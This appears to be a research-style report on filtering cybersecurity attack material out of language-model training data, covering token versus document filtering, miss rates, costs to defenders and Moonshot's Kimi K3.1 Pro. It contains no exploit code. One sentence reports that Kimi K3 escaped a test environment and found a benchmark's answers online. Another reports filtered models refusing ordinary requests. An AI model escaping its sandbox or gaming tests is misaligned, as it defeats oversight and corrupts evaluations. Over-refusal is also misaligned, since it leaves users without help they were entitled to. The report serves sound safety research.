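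In their data, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, a document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. If the same were true of the text RedSage flagged, token filtering could save about 45 billion tokens. In a company's report on a break-in, for example, it could hide a pasted exploit and keep the advice on recovering from the attack.

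Token filtering can also find medical passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a filter that works on whole documents has to either leave in many small medical passages or remove a lot of unrelated text.

Removing tokens was also much more effective than removing documents. Rathi and Radford measured how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered model when they removed tokens, and about 1/30 when they removed documents.

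A token classifier has to use the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The final classifier combines two models of 224 million parameters, one for each reading direction. Running it on all the training text would take about 2 percent of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model, roughly three times as much as running ModernBERT-base. A smaller classifier may be enough. One with 65 million parameters, trained on educational web text, found medical tokens slightly better than ModernBERT-large, which is six times its size.

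Security may be a harder subject for this method than medicine. In a competition write-up, the attack is often spread over ordinary sentences, commands and program output, many of which are harmless on their own. Hiding only the obvious parts could leave enough for a model to reconstruct the rest, but hiding every step would remove most of the document. Rathi and Radford warn that dual-use information is hard to filter correctly because the same knowledge can help or harm.

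### Why the loss may be negligible

The biology experiments suggest that developers can remove far more training text than a security filter would without making a model much less capable in general. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents for the main part of training, 16 times the share that RedSage flagged as security text. The average score on tests of general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The team repeated a small part of the remaining data so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

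Rathi and Radford got similar results. Their filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in non-science subjects and in sciences other than medicine and biology. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, which they had removed. By analogy, a security filter would be most likely to affect neighbouring skills such as network administration and low-level programming.

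One commercial model offers some evidence that programming ability can survive filtering. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed security-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept its general coding skills. Moonshot also made cuts to the practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, as 65.7 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 percent.

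K3.1 Pro is clearly still good at programming. But these scores don't show how much the cuts hurt its performance, because there is no Terminal-Bench result for a version trained without the cuts.

Much of the lost text is also replaceable. At least half of the security text that RedSage flagged probably consists of repeats, and a model learns less from repeats than from new text. Defenders can also supply missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use biological knowledge provided this way. A security team could likewise give its assistant the relevant vulnerability record or manual, though attackers can also give a model an exploit.

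### Why defenders may bear the cost

General knowledge tests contain few security questions, so they can miss a loss that matters to defenders. The gains from training on additional security text give a better idea of how much filtering could lose. Yu and colleagues trained an existing model on their Primus collections, and its combined score on security tests rose by 15.9 percent. The RedSage model scored up to 5.6 points higher on security tests than other models of its size.

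Kassianik and colleagues trained a model on 5.1 billion tokens of security text, with mixed results. Its accuracy at matching vulnerability records to the underlying type of programming error rose from 63 to 72 percent, and its accuracy on a test of knowledge about threats rose from 62 to 66 percent. On two other security tests, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

These teams added text to models that had already learned about security from the web, so the gains aren't direct estimates of what a model would lose through filtering. The loss could be larger, because a model probably learns more from the first few billion tokens on a subject than from later ones. It could be smaller if the remaining text covers the same facts. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with harmless security text and one without, and compare them on defensive tasks.

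Moonshot compared two such models on a test of hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 percent of the tasks, and a similar version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. The tasks involved finding and exploiting flaws in software, which defenders also do to check their own systems. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their software, including old systems that get little attention. If the same drop applies to that work, the cuts also make the model less useful to defenders. The 9.5-point drop is small compared with the improvement over the previous version, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent.

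Filtering whole documents can also make a model less helpful on unrelated subjects. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data without medical documents often refused ordinary requests too, at nearly the same rate as medical questions. Models trained with token filtering rarely did. A security filter that removes whole documents could similarly produce a model that refuses an administrator's routine question about passwords.

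Developers can restore some of the lost text by hand. Without its attack material, general computing tutorials and internet standards, the RedSage collection holds about 290 million tokens from sources such as vulnerability records, security news, company websites and government guidelines. This is around 1 percent of the distinct security text that RedSage's classifier found on the web, but it includes many of the sources defenders use most, and adding it back takes almost no computing.

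Another option, suggested by Rathi and Radford, is to give the public a filtered model and trusted users one with full knowledge. The developer wouldn't have to train the second model from scratch. Because filtering matters most early in training, the developer could teach the filtered model the missing material with a reasonable amount of computing. But someone would have to decide which defenders to trust, and those who work for small organisations or study security on their own might find it hardest to qualify.

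## What gets past a filter, and how often must it be renewed?

A filter that catches 90 percent of attack documents will probably miss at least one version of any heavily copied exploit. A developer has to filter each new batch of data. This takes little computing, and most of the recurring work is checking that the filter still detects attack material. Filtering can't stop a model from retrieving such material later through web search. Moonshot, the one large developer known to have removed hacking material from training and measured the effect, reported a modest drop in hacking ability. Its test may have had as few as 21 tasks.

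### The chance of missing a copy

Suppose that a filter catches each copy of an exploit with probability r, independently of the other copies. It then catches all k copies with probability

rᵏ

The Leiden collection has about 13 repositories for each CVE it covers. If r is 0.9, the filter has a 0.9¹³, or about 25 percent, chance of catching all 13. It would remove 90 percent of the text but still miss at least one copy for about three out of four CVEs.

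| Share of copies caught | All 3 caught (distinct versions per CVE) | All 13 caught (repositories per CVE) | All 408 caught (original Log4Shell repositories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 25% | Almost never |
| 98% | 94% | 77% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 97% | 88% | 1.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 66% |

RedSage's classifier found about 90 percent of the security texts in its test. A filter would have to catch 99.2 percent of such texts to have a 90 percent chance of catching all 13 copies.

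### Why most flaws do better than 25 percent

A classifier gives identical copies the same score, so it catches or misses them together. The Leiden collection has about three distinct versions per CVE. Counting only these versions raises the chance of catching every copy for a CVE to 73 percent.

Different versions also tend to be caught or missed together, because some attacks are harder to recognise no matter who describes them. A filter that catches every copy of half of all exploits, and 80 percent of the copies of the other half, would still catch 90 percent on average. If an exploit has 13 copies, this filter has a 100 percent chance of catching them all in the easy half and a 5 percent chance in the hard half. The overall chance is 53 percent, about twice the original estimate.

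The average of 13 is also misleading because a few famous flaws account for many of the repositories. If nine CVEs had one repository each and a tenth had 121, the average would be 13. The filter would completely remove about eight of the ten CVEs, but it would almost never catch every copy of the tenth.

With any of these corrections, the filter is still expected to miss 10 percent of all copies, but the misses are concentrated on fewer flaws. A developer can therefore expect to remove most obscure exploits entirely but leave some material on the best-known ones in the data.

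### Copies that deduplication can and can't find

Deduplication before filtering lowers k and can also help the filter. If the software records which pages are near-copies, the developer can remove a whole group when the classifier flags any page in it. With three slightly different copies and a 90 percent chance of catching each, the filter would have a 99.9 percent chance of catching at least one. The real gain would be smaller because near-copies get similar scores. Removing whole groups would also remove more harmless pages. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pages, a group of six harmless copies has up to a 6 percent chance of removal.

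Translations, paraphrases and separate write-ups of the same task survive deduplication, so they keep k high. Language models have also made translations and paraphrases easy to produce.

A filter that works on whole documents can also miss a short attack passage in an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned basic French from the few French quotations in its English training documents. Commands scattered across thousands of forum answers could similarly teach a model some attack techniques, even if no single answer looks like an attack guide.

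### How much a model learns from what remains

A missed copy matters less if the model needs many examples to learn. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this by training a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish. They wanted it to learn English but not Spanish, so they removed Spanish stories, deliberately leaving some in as if a classifier had missed them. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few of these stories remained.

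They also tested a method that tolerates missed text better. Flagged stories stay in the training data, but training on them updates only a small reserved part of the model, which the developer deletes afterwards. Training on stories that the classifier missed also changed mainly this part. The method suppressed Spanish better than filtering whenever some stories were unlabelled, though the model's English was slightly worse. In a larger test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 percent.

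The Spanish result is a better guide to general hacking skill than to knowledge of a particular flaw. A model can learn general hacking skill from many different exploits, just as it can learn Spanish from any Spanish story, but an exploit for one program may reveal little about a flaw in another.

Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about imperfect filters. They found that even a poor classifier can work well if the developer trains with enough computing power and lowers the classifier's threshold, though this removes more harmless text. They also found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, while Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models need fewer examples to learn something dangerous. Both can be true because Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with unfiltered ones. A large filtered model can perform much worse than its unfiltered counterpart but still perform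 better on the filtered subject than a small filtered model. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and neither team's results show how a few missed documents would affect today's largest models.

### What a developer has to repeat

A developer can reuse most of a filter when new data arrives.

| What changes | What the developer has to do | What stays usable |
|---|---|---|
| A new crawl arrives | Score the new pages | Classifier and labels |
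| New CVEs appear | Usually nothing beyond scoring the new pages | Classifier and labels |
| The cleaning software changes | Check a sample and perhaps reset the threshold | Labels, and often the classifier |
| A new kind of attack or page appears | Label examples, retrain, and score all the data again | Old labels |
| The developer wants a stricter filter | Apply a lower threshold | Stored scores |

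Scoring a new crawl takes little computing. The snapshots that RedSage searched average 165 billion tokens each, and running its classifier on one takes about 0.007 percent of the computing needed to train the 8-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier. Scoring a year's worth, nine or ten snapshots, takes less than 0.1 percent.

Storing the scores for all 24.5 billion FineWeb documents would also take little space, 98 gigabytes at four bytes per document. If the last stage of the filter uses a large language model, the developer should store its decisions too, because many pages in a new crawl will be repeats.

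A new CVE doesn't usually require a new classifier, because exploits for new flaws tend to resemble those for old ones. But the amount of new material varies a lot. Robin The's search for CVEs numbered 2021 found 239 repositories from January of that year and 1,380 from September, including forks. Filtering only for recent flaws would miss a lot, since people keep publishing repositories about a flaw for years.

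New kinds of attack are a bigger problem. RedSage's classifier was trained on text collected by 2021, before people began writing about "prompt injection", which tricks a language model with instructions hidden in its input. The classifier may recognise pages about it from other security vocabulary, but nobody has measured how well. Primus's results on Nemotron-CC suggest that a classifier can also become less reliable when only the way the data is cleaned changes.

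#### Checking for missed material

Reading random pages is a poor way to find out what a filter misses. Suppose FineWeb contains 1 million attack documents and the filter misses 100,000 of them. A reviewer would then have to read about 245,000 of the remaining pages to find one attack document.

It is much easier to collect new attack documents from known sources and count how many the filter catches. If it caught 90 percent of 200 documents, the margin of error would be about 4 points. At two minutes per document, an expert could confirm that all 200 are attack material in less than seven hours. However, the estimate would probably be too high, because material from well-known sources is likely to resemble the classifier's training examples.

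The developer needs to run the filter before every stage of training that adds data, including later updates to an existing model. Filtering the new data doesn't remove what the model has already learned. A company that builds on an older model trained on unfiltered data therefore starts with whatever that model learned about attacks.

### What a model can read after training

A model with web search can also find exploits published after its training ended, so filtering its training data doesn't keep this material away from it. It can read what it finds instead of relying on what it learned in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, can process 1 million tokens at once, enough for about 54 competition write-ups of the average length in the RedSage collection. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model combining web search with other software to build games. The same ability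 would let it look up a vulnerability and then write code.

A model may search the web when it isn't supposed to. Constantin reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online.

Filtering can still slow an attacker down. A model trained on filtered data may fail to search for the right things, and it may be worse at distinguishing a real exploit from the many fakes or at adapting one to a different server. But the biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt, so the protection is limited.

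A developer who controls the search tool can run the same filter on each page before the model reads it. According to a Russian news report, *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. RedSage's classifier has 149 million parameters, so checking a page would add about 0.14 percent to the computing needed to read it. But people who download a model can connect it to an unfiltered search tool.

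### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data

Moonshot noticed that its models became better at exploiting software with more training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation, which attributed some of the skill to security text in the mid-training data and the rest to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. Moonshot removed both the security text and the security tasks for the released model.

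It measured the effect by testing versions of the model with and without the cuts on real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the mail server Exim. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to write a working exploit.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
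| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3. The cuts also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted by AsiaOne, of not releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

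These differences may rest on very few tasks. All four scores match a test with 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. The only other totals below 100 that fit are multiples of 21. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with the cuts, and luck could easily cause a difference that small. With 63 tasks the difference would be six, which is stronger evidence but still inconclusive.

#### What the comparison leaves open

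Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the two models share a base. Filtering data at a later stage could not remove what K3 had already learned from web pages and code. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was much less effective when it began partway through training, so filtering from the start might have had a larger effect than Moonshot measured.

The company also removed text and practice tasks at the same time. The whole drop could have come from removing the tasks, so the result doesn't show that filtering the text had any effect. Separating the two effects would take two more versions of the model, one with only the text removed and one with only the tasks removed.

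The amount of data removed is unknown too. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data, and the press reports give no figure either, so the result can't be converted into points lost per billion tokens removed, or compared with the 0.5 percent of FineWeb that RedSage flagged.

The test gives the model the source code and a hint, so it mainly measures whether the model can work out an exploit itself. Filtering might do more to reduce the model's memory of published exploits, which the test hardly measures. As Antipov points out, a score of 81 percent doesn't mean the model could break into 81 percent of programs.

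TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot has published the weights on Hugging Face, so outsiders can now test the released model. They could use the simulated company network on which the US standards agency NIST reports results for K3. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished all 32 in one of ten attempts. But outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison without the unfiltered version, which the company has not released.

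Users can also retrain the released model on attack material, and Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the lost skill. In biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens. But Shilov and colleagues needed only 85 to 92 million tokens to bring a much smaller filtered model's biology knowledge back to the level of an unfiltered one. Both teams filtered from the start of training, so K3.1 Pro may recover faster. The best-known attack guides, write-ups and exploit archives alone hold roughly as much text as Shilov and colleagues needed.
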